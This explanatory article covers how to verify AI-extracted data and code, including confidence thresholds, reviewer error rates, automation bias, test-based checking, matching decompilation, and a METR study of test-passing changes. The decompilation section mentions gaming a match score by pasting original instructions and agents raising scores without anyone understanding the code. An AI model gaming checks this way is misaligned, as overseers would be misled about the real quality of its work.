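Scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the values are right, so that nine in ten of the values scored 0.9 are correct. The scores also have to rank right values above wrong ones, which calibration doesn't guarantee. If a model is right on 97% of fields, giving every field a score of 0.97 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the bookkeeper choose which ones to check. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

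Scores that rank the fields well can still be too high. If every wrong value scores 0.95 and every right one 0.99, the AUROC is 1, but someone who reads 0.95 as a 95% chance of being right will accept all the errors. This is fairly easy to fix by comparing the scores with the truth on some labelled fields and rescaling them. *Can You Trust the Confidence?* (2026) tested seven models on deliberately degraded documents and found that some were almost perfectly calibrated and others severely overconfident. Each model therefore needs its own correction, which changes the scores but not their order.

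*Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) recommends trusting a model's confidence scores first when it is looking something up or giving a structured answer, and last when it is writing a free-form description. Software can therefore also predict which answers are wrong more reliably for fields than for prose.

In an invented example, 30 of 1,000 fields are wrong. As before, checking a field costs $0.10, fixing an error costs $0.50, and each error that gets through costs $40. The reviewer catches 90% of the errors she is shown.

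| | Accept at 0.80 or above | Accept at 0.98 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Fields accepted (coverage) | 940 (94%) | 700 (70%) |
| Wrong among those accepted | 10 | 1 |
| Accuracy of those accepted | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Fields sent to a person | 60 | 300 |
| Wrong among those sent | 20 | 29 |
| Total cost | $495 | $199 |

The higher threshold sends five times as many fields to the bookkeeper, which adds $24 in checking costs but avoids far more in losses. It is also cheaper than checking everything, which cost $233.50 in the earlier example, because skipping 700 fields saves $70 and the one error among them costs less than that.

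Under the earlier rule, a field was worth checking if its chance of being wrong was above about 0.3%, so with perfectly calibrated scores the best threshold would be about 0.997. But it would be hard to know whether the scores were that well calibrated. Even if she checked 1,000 accepted fields and found no errors, she could say with 95% confidence only that the error rate was below about 0.3%.

### Thresholds on real records

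Land registers in Bangladesh are handwritten, and one wrong digit in a plot number attaches the land to the wrong record. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, now in government use, in which a model drafts each record and a person checks every draft. If a page passes the confidence threshold, the reviewer sees the values in large type beside the scan and can confirm them with one keypress. Otherwise, she goes through every field.

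These are the results for the registers' index pages, from villages that the model hadn't seen in training:

| Threshold | Pages passed to a quick check | Passed pages that were fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 73.0% | 98.6% |
| 0.99 | 52.8% | 99.3% |
| 0.999 | 12.6% | 99.9% |

At the system's threshold of 0.99, 19 of the 2,702 passed pages (0.7%) contained an error. Cutting that rate to 0.1% would mean giving up three quarters of the quick checks.

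Accuracy varied between villages more than the averages show. In 5 of the 15 test villages, fewer than 99% of the passed pages were correct, and no threshold that Munim and colleagues tried reached 99% in every village while still passing a useful share of pages. They recommend starting each new village with a stricter threshold and auditing the pages that pass. The same advice would suit a company that starts receiving receipts from a new country.

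A model writes its answer in short pieces of text called tokens and assigns a probability to each. The system uses the lowest probability in the field as the field's score. This gave an AUROC of 0.946 for whole pages, while the probability of the first token gave 0.525, barely better than guessing. *Can You Trust the Confidence?* had found the first token's probability more useful than the average. But the misread digit in a plot number can be anywhere, so a high probability for the first digit is little evidence that the whole number is right.

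Munim and colleagues also timed four operators. On index pages, the operators worked 3.3 times as fast as when typing if the page was sent for a quick check, and 2.9 times as fast if it was sent for a full review. Most of the saving came from having a draft, whichever review the page got. The choice of review mattered more for full land records, where they worked 4.7 times as fast with a quick check and 1.9 times as fast with a full review.

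### Separate scores for the value and its location

A value can be right even though the box marking its location is wrong. If 27.00 appears beside "Total" and again in the card payment line, software may box the wrong one, or miss both and box the shop's address. The reverse happens when the box is around the correct price but the model reads 4.50 as 4.80. A less obvious error occurs when an invoice has two dates and the model returns the invoice date as the due date, with the box around the invoice date. Someone who compares only the digits will approve it, so she also has to read the label next to them.

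These errors have different consequences. A wrong box around nothing relevant wastes the reviewer's time, but a wrong value ends up in the accounts if nobody reviews it. Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, therefore give the value and its location separate scores. Their system has three stages:

1. An existing extractor, Gemini 3 Flash, returns the values. The researchers use it as it is and can't see inside it.
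2. A much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, receives the page and the values and returns a box for each value.
3. A small neural network estimates the probability that the value is right and, separately, the probability that the box is right.

The network in the last stage uses four kinds of evidence. The first is the probability the small model assigned to the coordinates it wrote. The second is that model's internal activations, the numbers it computed while writing the coordinates, which the researchers can read because the model's weights are public. The third is features of the image inside the box. The fourth comes from a conventional text-recognition program, which reads the words in the box and compares them with the value.

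On new documents of the same kinds as those in training, mostly invoices and other business pages, the coordinate probabilities alone gave an AUROC of 0.730 for values. Adding the internal activations and image features raised it to 0.914. Those results used the small model as released, which placed only 42% of boxes correctly. After Harikrishnan and colleagues trained it on 10,500 documents, it placed 85% correctly, and the AUROC for values reached 0.940 with all the evidence combined.

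Value scores don't seem to depend on the model finding the right box. Among the 8,854 fields that the untrained small model had located wrongly, the value score still separated right from wrong values with an AUROC of 0.918. The score did worse on fields that share a type with another field, such as an invoice date and a due date. A company could reasonably send such fields to a person more often.

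The next table shows how much work the system would save, which AUROC doesn't measure. The results are for the trained small model with a threshold of 0.80. The two unfamiliar sets are notices from large shareholders and registration forms for foreign agents. "Right overall" is the accuracy if the user accepted every field.

| | Familiar documents | Shareholder notices | Foreign-agent forms |
|---|---|---|---|
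| Values accepted | 52% | 45% | 23% |
| Right among those accepted | 92.7% | 83.5% | 97.0% |
| Right overall | 60.0% | 77.2% | 86.4% |
| Locations accepted | 77% | 63% | 31% |
| Right among those accepted | 94.1% | 67.8% | 77.5% |
| Right overall | 85.2% | 58.6% | 69.9% |

On familiar documents, the system accepts about half of the values, and 7.3% of those are wrong. That is a large improvement on 40%, but the bookkeeper wouldn't put those values into the accounts unchecked. The true error rates are probably lower, because the test counted any difference beyond capital letters and spaces as an error, even a correct date in another format.

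The scores are much less reliable on unfamiliar documents. The AUROC for values falls to 0.611 on the shareholder notices and 0.783 on the foreign-agent forms. For locations on the foreign-agent forms, a stricter threshold left more fields for a person to review and made the accepted boxes less accurate. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.90 cut coverage from 58% to 23%, and the share of accepted boxes that were right fell from 84.2% to 74.5%.

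A little extra training recovered most of the lost performance for locations. With 117 labelled fields from ten shareholder notices, the AUROC for locations rose from 0.641 to 0.905. With 124 fields from fifty foreign-agent forms, it rose from 0.675 to 0.829. Annotators in the earlier examples took 22 to 39 seconds per value, so typing about 120 values would take roughly an hour, plus the time to draw the boxes.

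Training on the same labels raised the value score's AUROC from 0.605 to 0.799 on the shareholder notices but lowered it from 0.841 to 0.745 on the foreign-agent forms. The drop is possibly because Gemini was already right on 86% of values in those forms, so 124 labelled fields would contain only about 17 errors to learn from. A company adopting such a system should therefore set aside some labelled fields to test whether the extra training helped.

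A company might not need the small trained model. On the shareholder notices, searching the page's recognised text for the extracted value located 68.6% of fields correctly, compared with 58.6% for the model. The notices are printed forms that mostly show each value exactly as the extractor returns it. On the familiar documents, where extractors more often reformat a value, text search located 56.5% of fields, compared with 85.2% for the model.

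### Asking the model, or asking it again

A cheaper option is to ask the model how sure it is. *Correct and consistent extraction*, a page of University of Maryland course notes, lists this among ways to catch doubtful values, but the teacher adds that he hasn't had much luck with it. Researchers at the Singapore bank OCBC had the same trouble. Their paper, *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, tested two models on invoices and advertising order forms, and the models' stated confidence gave AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.74. In one case Gemini, with a stated confidence of 94%, mistook the date a document was printed for its issue date. The printed date was legible, so reading it would have given no reason for doubt.

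Another option is to run the extraction several times and check whether the answers agree. This catches errors that vary from run to run. If a price is so blurred that the model returns 4.50 twice and 4.80 three times, someone should look at it. But if a fold in the paper makes a 3 look like an 8, all five runs may return 8. In the OCBC tests, running each extraction five times did no better than stated confidence, with AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.73. When errors among accepted fields were limited to 10%, either method could accept at most 7% of fields. The bank's full system, which also used the page layout, text recognition and a second model, could accept 49% to 72%.

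In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) got a slightly better result from five runs on invoices, with an AUROC of 0.744 compared with 0.692 for stated confidence. He points out that five runs can produce only a handful of different scores. If most fields get five out of five, the bookkeeper can't rank them to choose the most doubtful hundred.

Kumar instead uses a different prompt for each of the two readings. One prompt names each field to extract, which pushes the model to supply a value even if the receipt has none. The other tells the model to list the values visible on the receipt, which makes it more likely to miss an inconspicuous value but less likely to invent one. An invoice number that appears only in the first reading is therefore suspicious. Kumar combined this comparison with text-recognition and image-quality signals to score each field, and the highest-scoring 80% were 99.1% accurate.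 But the test had only 267 fields, so this means about two errors in 214, and the true error rate could be above 3%.

Agreement can be even more misleading on difficult questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed answers to graduate-level science questions, with fifty runs of each question. On 77% of the questions, GPT-4.1, an older model, gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs, and 48% of those answers were wrong. A smaller version of the model was less consistent but about as accurate. Receipts are much easier, so the error rate would be far lower, but a model's consistency isn't independent evidence that it has read a receipt correctly.

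### When different systems share a mistake

Comparing the outputs of systems from different companies usually works better than running one system repeatedly. In the OCBC tests on real invoices, adding a second model raised the share of fields the bank could accept at a 10% error rate from about 40% to 49%. The gain depends on the systems making different mistakes. Suppose two systems each misread 3% of fields. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 9 fields in 10,000, and their wrong values will often differ. If they share a third of their errors, they will return the same wrong value on 100 fields in 10,000.

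Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

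These figures overstate the problem for receipts, because a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, while a total can be misread in thousands of ways. Two systems are unlikely to both misread 27.00 as 21.06 by coincidence. They are much more likely to agree on a wrong value if the receipt contains a plausible one, such as a subtotal, a second date, or a date whose day and month could be swapped.

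In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, two models each extracted 384 fields from eight orthopaedic studies. They gave the same response on 342 fields, but 27 of those responses were only partly correct, and a person reviewing only the disagreements would have missed them. Both models were wrong on another 15 fields. These figures are only a rough guide for receipts, since medical papers often require more interpretation.

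Systems can also make the same mistake by replacing the printed word with a more likely one. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *When VLMs Trust Context*, generated 781 images of signs and labels with deliberate misspellings in scenes that suggested the normal word, such as "ieopard" for a leopard. The 15 models they tested returned the normal spelling at rates from 8% to 59%. If a café is named "Coffe Corner", two systems may both change the name to "Coffee Corner" and appear to confirm each other.

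When Cheng and colleagues cropped the images to show only the text and a small margin, GPT-5.2's rate of "correcting" the spelling fell from 30% to 6%. If the extraction system marks where it found each field on a receipt, a company could similarly give a second system only that part of the image. The second system would check the characters more independently, but the crop might remove the label that shows whether the number is the subtotal or the total.

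## How well people catch errors when they compare data with a source

The receipt examples assume that the bookkeeper, who only has to compare two numbers, catches 90% of the wrong values she checks. In experiments where people compared typed data with the original, they often caught a far smaller share of the errors, and the share depended heavily on how they made the comparison.

### Checking by eye and typing twice

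Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to one of three methods of data entry. After some training, each student entered 30 data sheets. One group typed the data once, another typed it once and then compared the screen with the paper, and the third used double entry, typing everything twice and looking into any differences between the copies.

Checking by eye left about thirty times as many errors as double entry (2,958% more), and wasn't significantly better than typing the data once with no check. Because of these errors, two thirds of the students who checked by eye got the wrong value for coefficient alpha, which measures how well the items in a questionnaire agree with each other. Some values were off by more than 0.40, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

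A 2015 study from the same laboratory is closer to checking a model's output, because the students checked data they hadn't typed. Maxim, Curtis and colleagues, in *Double Entry*, gave 101 undergraduates a file with deliberate errors and the 20 paper sheets it came from, each with 26 values. The students used one of four methods:

| Method | Errors left (double entry = 1) | Extra time double entry took |
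|---|---|---|
| Double entry | 1 | |
| Reading the paper aloud alone | 2 | 34% |
| Checking by eye | 2.4 | 45% |
| Listening to someone else read it aloud | 4.7 | 60% |

In another study from the same laboratory, which Maxim and colleagues cite, double entry again left the fewest errors, but by a much smaller margin, as the other methods left only 20% more. It is fairly well established that double entry is more accurate, but not by how much. Most of the students in the 2015 study had no research experience, and professionals might catch more errors by eye.

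Double entry works because it replaces a search with a short list. Someone checking the 20 sheets by eye has to compare 520 values, nearly all of which match, and if her attention slips on one that doesn't, nothing alerts her. With double entry, she types the values again and a program lists the places where the two copies differ. If each copy has errors in 1% of its values, and in different places, the list has about ten entries, each showing her exactly where to look for an error.

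Double entry misses a mistake that appears in both copies, for example when a handwritten 7 looks like a 1. The person checking can also resolve a mismatch incorrectly. In an older comparison that Maxim and colleagues cite, people caught 69.0% of errors with double entry and 39.9% by reading aloud with a partner.

Suppose the prices in the earlier example of 1,000 receipt fields with 30 errors stay the same, but checking by eye catches only 40% of the errors. Suppose also that typing the fields again takes 45% longer than checking by eye and leaves 2.4 times fewer errors.

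| Per 1,000 fields | No check | By eye | Typing again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | $0 | $100 | $145 |
| Errors left | 30 | 18 | 7.5 |
| Repairs | $0 | $6 | $11 |
| Loss from errors left | $1,200 | $720 | $300 |
| Total | $1,200 | $826 | $456 |

Checking by eye is still worth the money, but it costs far more overall than the $233.50 in the original example. Retyping the fields is cheaper than either alternative, but the bookkeeper would be doing by hand the job she wanted the model to do. She might retype only the fields where a mistake would be expensive.

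In that arrangement, the model is one of the two typists. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on 30 medical articles from which two people had already extracted data. ChatGPT's precision was 91% and its recall 89%, so a person would have to resolve a fair number of mismatches caused by its errors. The mismatches also expose human errors. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2024) describes a test in which Claude extracted 160 items from ten clinical trials. Comparing its answers with the human answer key revealed 21 minor errors in the key, including one that confused 1.1 with 11.1.

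### Which errors people notice

Most companies will have someone check by eye, because it is quicker. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this on 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A value labelled "according to the AI" appeared above each table, and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the values themselves, so they knew which were wrong and how.

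Participants caught 82% of the values with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell, such as the right row but the wrong year. They caught only 31% of the values that broke a rule for what counts as a valid figure, such as the rule that it must cover the whole company. Those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

These errors have close equivalents on a receipt. Reading 4.50 as 4.80 is a wrong digit, and returning the subtotal as the total is a wrong cell. Returning the hotel guest's zero balance as the cost of the stay is more like breaking a rule, since the number is on the bill but means something else. The bookkeeper knows her own rules better than someone who has just read a tutorial, so she would probably catch more than 31% of rule errors. The digit errors are more worrying, because people missed nearly one in five even though the table was right below the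 value and more than half of the values that counted towards the results were wrong.

Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on a wrong value, about the same as the 55 seconds they spent on a right one. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference, but it was only £0.75. Participants with a favourable view of AI accepted more of the wrong values.

Half of the participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer wrong values than the other half, but also fewer right ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. In accounting, missing an error is usually worse than looking twice at a correct value, so it might help to let reviewers flag a value with one click and leave the correction for later.

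### When almost every value is right

If a model is right on 97% of fields, a reviewer sees about 32 correct values for every wrong one. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. It occurs in airport baggage screening and in radiology.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, even though they knew the proportion in advance. Majority votes of seven students missed even more, because a vote helps only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the students were slightly more often wrong than right about the cancerous cells.

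The researchers then ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. Of the images that needed labels, 20% showed cancerous cells. Workers also labeled images with known answers, which gave them feedback. Raising the share of cancerous cells among the feedback images from 20% to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

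Judging a blood cell is harder than comparing two numbers, so the effect may be weaker for receipts. But a company could easily copy the method by planting fields with known errors in the reviewer's queue. If the reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the company also learns that her detection rate is around 80%, at least for similar errors. Sending her only the fields with low confidence scores has a similar effect, because a larger share of them are wrong.

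As models improve, their errors become rarer, which may strengthen the prevalence effect. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors when one field in ten is wrong might catch a smaller share when one in a hundred is. The reviewed data would still contain far fewer errors, but her review would account for less of its accuracy.

### A model and a reviewer against two people

The best evidence on checking a model's work comes from medicine. A systematic review gathers every study on a question, and the reviewers copy patient numbers, doses, results and other details from each article into a table. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of doing this in six reviews already under way, covering 63 studies and 9,341 items. In one, Claude extracted the data and a person checked it. In the other, one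 person extracted the data and another checked it.

| | Claude and a reviewer | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Items wrong | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Reported items correctly extracted | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Extracted items that were correct | 99.2% | 98.9% |

A major error is one that could lead to a false conclusion if left uncorrected. The difference in major errors is small enough to be due to chance. The Claude-assisted method was at least as accurate and saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

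Both methods included a check by a person who had the article, and about one item in ten was still wrong afterwards. Some of those errors are debatable. Gartlehner mentions a case where vague instructions led one team to take the results for all patients assigned to a treatment and the other to take the results for those who had followed it as planned. But the true error rates could be higher, because the judges who decided which team was right looked up the article only when the two teams disagreed, so they would not have counted an item that both teams missed.

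The study used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which are long out of date. Newer comparisons are scarce. For *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence for Data Extraction in Systematic Literature Reviews*, Mishra, Vats and Wang searched in May 2026 for studies published since January 2025 and found only seven that met their criteria, including this one. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*, a 2026 protocol, describes plans to repeat the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 trials in children.

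Elicit, a company that sells software for systematic reviews, reports that its tool matched experienced reviewers in a randomised trial with 5,100 data points, with a "hallucination rate" of 1.0%. Elicit has a commercial interest in this result, and the rate measures values the tool made up. In the study by Gartlehner and colleagues, the most common error was a missed item, whether or not the team used Claude.

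### Why missed items get past the reviewer

A reviewer checking a table of extracted values looks for each value in the article. If the table lists 48 patients in the treatment group, she finds the sentence about that group and checks the number. When the table omits a value, she has no number to look up. If the entry for patients who dropped out is "not reported", she has to confirm it by reading every part of the article that could mention dropouts, including the footnotes and the flow chart.

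This means confirming a value takes much less work than confirming a blank, and a reviewer in a hurry will be tempted to accept the blank. Many blanks are correct, since articles leave things out.

If ten fields are blank, she can save some time by reading the article once with a list of all ten, instead of searching it ten times. One reading is easy with a receipt but takes a while with a twenty-page article.

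In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026) had four clinicians each extract data from hospital records, for ten patients by hand and for another ten with help from a model. The software displayed each value the model found, and clicking a value opened the note it came from with the relevant passage highlighted. But the researchers acknowledge that if the model missed a value, that value was "invisible to the annotator". In an earlier test, the model had returned nothing for family history of cancer, although the answer key had values for it.

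The clinicians were nevertheless more accurate with the model (89%) than by hand (68%). Patients had a median of 279 notes, and someone searching that many by hand also misses things or stops at the first plausible answer. The gains were largest where the information was spread over several notes. A model can therefore reduce omissions overall, even though the ones it makes are hard to spot. The study was small, with 207 answers for each method, and a single clinician wrote the answer key.

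Models sometimes get more items wrong than they omit. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026) found that an AI tool got 13.35% of items wrong and missed 7.92%. It was worst on costs, where a quarter of its values were wrong. They counted errors before anyone corrected the output, whereas Gartlehner and colleagues counted errors that remained after a person had checked. If a reviewer mostly fixes wrong values, omissions will make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

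*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested several AI systems on 100 errors planted in ten research papers, and all of them struggled to detect omissions. Finding an omission in a paper is harder than filling in a blank field, because nobody tells the system what to look for. With a list of fields, a company can at least ask a second model to search the document for each one the first model left blank.

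### How long verification takes

A model's speed matters little if a person then has to check everything. Kasireddy, Chow and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, timed extraction from cancer studies. The model alone took 4.5 minutes per article, the model with human verification took 64.5 minutes, and extraction by hand took about 240. A faster model could therefore save at most 4.5 minutes per article, and any larger saving would have to come from faster or fewer checks.

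It is hard to tell how thorough that hour of checking was. The researchers count 117,889 data points from 20 articles, or nearly 5,900 per article. Checking that many in an hour would allow 0.6 seconds for each. Extracting them by hand in 240 minutes would allow only 2.4 seconds each, which is also implausible, so the count probably includes many blank or repeated entries.

Other studies show the same pattern with smaller numbers. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, a customised ChatGPT took 26.6 seconds per article, but human review brought the total to just under 14 minutes. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers extracted data with and without suggestions from the LEADS model. The suggestions saved them about half a minute per task and raised their accuracy from 80% to 85%.

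| | By hand | Model and reviewer | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasireddy and colleagues, per article | 240 min | 64.5 min | 73% |
| Neuse and colleagues, per patient | 9.4 min | 3.6 min | 62% |
| Customised ChatGPT, per article | 36 min | 14 min | 61% |
| Gartlehner's early results, per study | 142 min | 95 min | 33% |
| LEADS, per task | 114 s | 83 s | 27% |

The time savings range from about a quarter to three quarters, partly because the tasks differ and probably also because some reviewers checked more carefully than others. A large saving could mean that the software made checking easy or that the reviewer did little checking. To tell which, a company should also measure the errors that remain.

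### Deferring to the model

People also miss errors because of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of it. One is acting on the system's wrong advice, as when a reviewer approves a wrong total. The other is overlooking a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a reviewer accepts a blank field without checking the receipt.

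*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. But a mammogram has no printed rating to compare with the suggestion, so people would probably do much better with receipts.

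*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All four had experts doing tasks that matched their work, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to care about the answer. That is encouraging for the bookkeeper, who is affected by errors in her accounts, although the radiologists showed the bias despite also being experts doing a familiar task.

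*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users are more likely to defer to an AI output when it is harder to verify independently. If so, making output easier to check saves time and also makes people more willing to check it.

Explanations often fail to help people catch errors, possibly because they don't make answers easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. Highlighting a number on a scan meets that condition, but a generated paragraph defending the number may not, and it could make a wrong number more convincing.

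Another approach is to have people decide before they see the model's answer. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), military cadets and members of the public made an identification using a printed guide, then saw advice from an AI and could change their minds. They switched to wrong advice 9.0% of the time in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both rates are far below the rate for the mammograms, but the task was different, so the order of the steps may not be the reason. *AI Watchdog* reports that methods of this kind have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, but that three of them failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

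Extracting data before seeing a model's output amounts to double entry. In the systematic review *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, two researchers each extracted the data independently and only then compared it with Claude's version, so the model couldn't influence what they wrote down. In the quick check used in the Bangladeshi land-record system, the reviewer sees the model's values first, which is much faster but makes agreeing with them the easiest thing to do.

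Reviewers can't rely on their own impression of how carefully they have checked. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people supervise an AI agent that wrote programs, some with hidden defects. Participants who missed the defects were often very confident. Many had checked something, but too generally to reveal the problem.

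## Code and proofs that a computer can check

If a model's output is a program or a mathematical proof, a computer can do much of the checking, and do it more consistently than a human reviewer. Programmers check code with tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Mathematicians can use a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows. People still have to decide whether the tests cover the inputs that matter and whether the formal statement is the one they meant to prove.

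### Three tests and a fourth input

Suppose the bookkeeper wants to store every amount as a whole number of cents. She asks a model for a function that converts the text of an amount, and it writes this in the programming language Python:

```
def cents(text):
    return int(text.replace(".", ""))
```

The function deletes the decimal point and reads what is left as a whole number. She tries it on three amounts from her receipts, and a colleague later tries a fourth.

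| Input | Right answer | Function returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.00 | 2700 | 2700 | Pass |
| 4.50 | 450 | 450 | Pass |
| 0.99 | 99 | 99 | Pass |
| 27 | 2700 | 27 | Fail |

If a café prints 27 without decimals, the lunch goes into the accounts as 27 cents. The first three tests all used amounts with two decimals, and a thousand more of that kind would have passed too, so the variety of the inputs matters more than their number. An amount such as 1,250.00 does less harm, because the comma makes the function stop with an error message that she will notice.

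Each test needs an input and the right answer for it. The bookkeeper can work out both in her head, but writing good tests for a larger program takes effort, so people are tempted to ask the model to write them too.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write tests from descriptions of short programming exercises, then ran the tests on programs already known to be right or wrong. The models' tests accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs, because the tests required behavior that wasn't in the descriptions. For the bookkeeper, such a test might fail any function that accepts a negative amount, though she needs negative amounts for refunds. The same models did much better when they only had to judge whether a given program was correct.

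Most of these were small models that answered without reasoning first. Reasoning narrowed the gap for a version of Claude Opus but didn't help GPT-5.1. It worked better to discard every set of tests that rejected a program known to be correct. When Chen and colleagues did this, the surviving sets wrongly rejected at most 5% of correct programs. Only 5% to 39% of the sets survived, but many of the others were easy to repair because the models had mostly chosen good inputs and got the expected answers wrong. After the researchers replaced those answers with the output of a correct program, the tests still caught 94% of wrong programs. The bookkeeper could likewise have the model suggest inputs such as "27", then fill in the right answers herself.

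### Rebuilding a game from the finished program

Reconstructing a video game's source code is a kind of programming that can be checked against the original, as receipt fields can be checked against the receipt. A company sells a game as machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out. A program called a compiler produced this code from source code that the programmers wrote and usually never published. Hobbyists reconstruct the source code so that they can modify the game or run it on newer machines.

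In *matching decompilation*, they write new source code, compile it with the same compiler and settings as the original, and compare the two sets of instructions. Lewis, in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, describes how he gave this job to AI agents for a snowboarding game. The agent works on one function at a time:

1. It compiles its attempt and gets a score from 0% to 100% for how closely the instructions match.
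2. It looks for a place where they differ and writes down why.
3. It makes one change, in a new file so that it can't spoil a better earlier attempt.
4. It compiles again and repeats the process until the score reaches 100%.

A bookkeeper has to compare a receipt's fields with the photograph because no program can turn the fields back into the photograph. A compiler can turn source code back into machine code, so a computer can compare the result with the original. This comparison also catches omissions, because the two won't match if the new code leaves out an instruction.

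A perfect match doesn't guarantee that the new code is easy to understand or free of bugs. One of Lewis's functions takes a number, changes it to four if it is lower, and passes it on. A programmer can see this from the instructions, but has to work out from the rest of the game why the minimum is four and give the function a sensible name. Lewis also points out that someone could get a perfect score by pasting the original instructions into the new file, without explaining anything. A matching copy also reproduces any bugs in the original game.

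Lewis wrote in 2025 that relying on an agent alone wouldn't get anyone far, but that changed within about a year. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that decomp.dev, a site where hobbyists tracked their progress in reverse-engineering video games, announced in October that it was closing because AI had made the work too easy. Its administrator wrote that a moderately sized game used to take several contributors years. Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes three months of work with AI agents on a complete recreation of a popular first-person shooter. According to OpenAI figures cited in Popular AI's *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the problems on its first attempt on a benchmark for analysing finished programs, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TechSpot's *Decompilation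 on Steroids* attributes the agents' success partly to having an answer to check against.

The administrator of decomp.dev also complained that the match score had become "a hollow numbers game". When every fraction of a percent took human effort, a high score was a sign that somebody understood the code. An agent can now raise the score without anyone reading what it wrote.

### Would a project accept code that passes its tests?

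Most software has tests that cover only part of what its users want, and no finished original to compare it with. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how much such tests leave out. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, a model writes a change to the project's code, and a program runs tests on the result.

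METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 changes that five models had written for 95 of these problems. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and this time accepted only 68%.

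METR divided the share of each model's changes that maintainers accepted by that 68%, because even the accepted human work would have scored only 68%. A model with 34% of its changes accepted therefore scored 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24 percentage points below their scores from the tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

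Some of the rejections were about style, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others were more serious because the change broke something else or didn't fix the problem. The style rejections seem to have been partly a matter of taste, since maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes but rated about 85% of them as at least 80% of the way to acceptable.

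The tests rarely rejected valid solutions. The maintainers also reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and found a valid solution to only one. Other benchmarks may reject valid solutions more often. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change and a different solution may fail.

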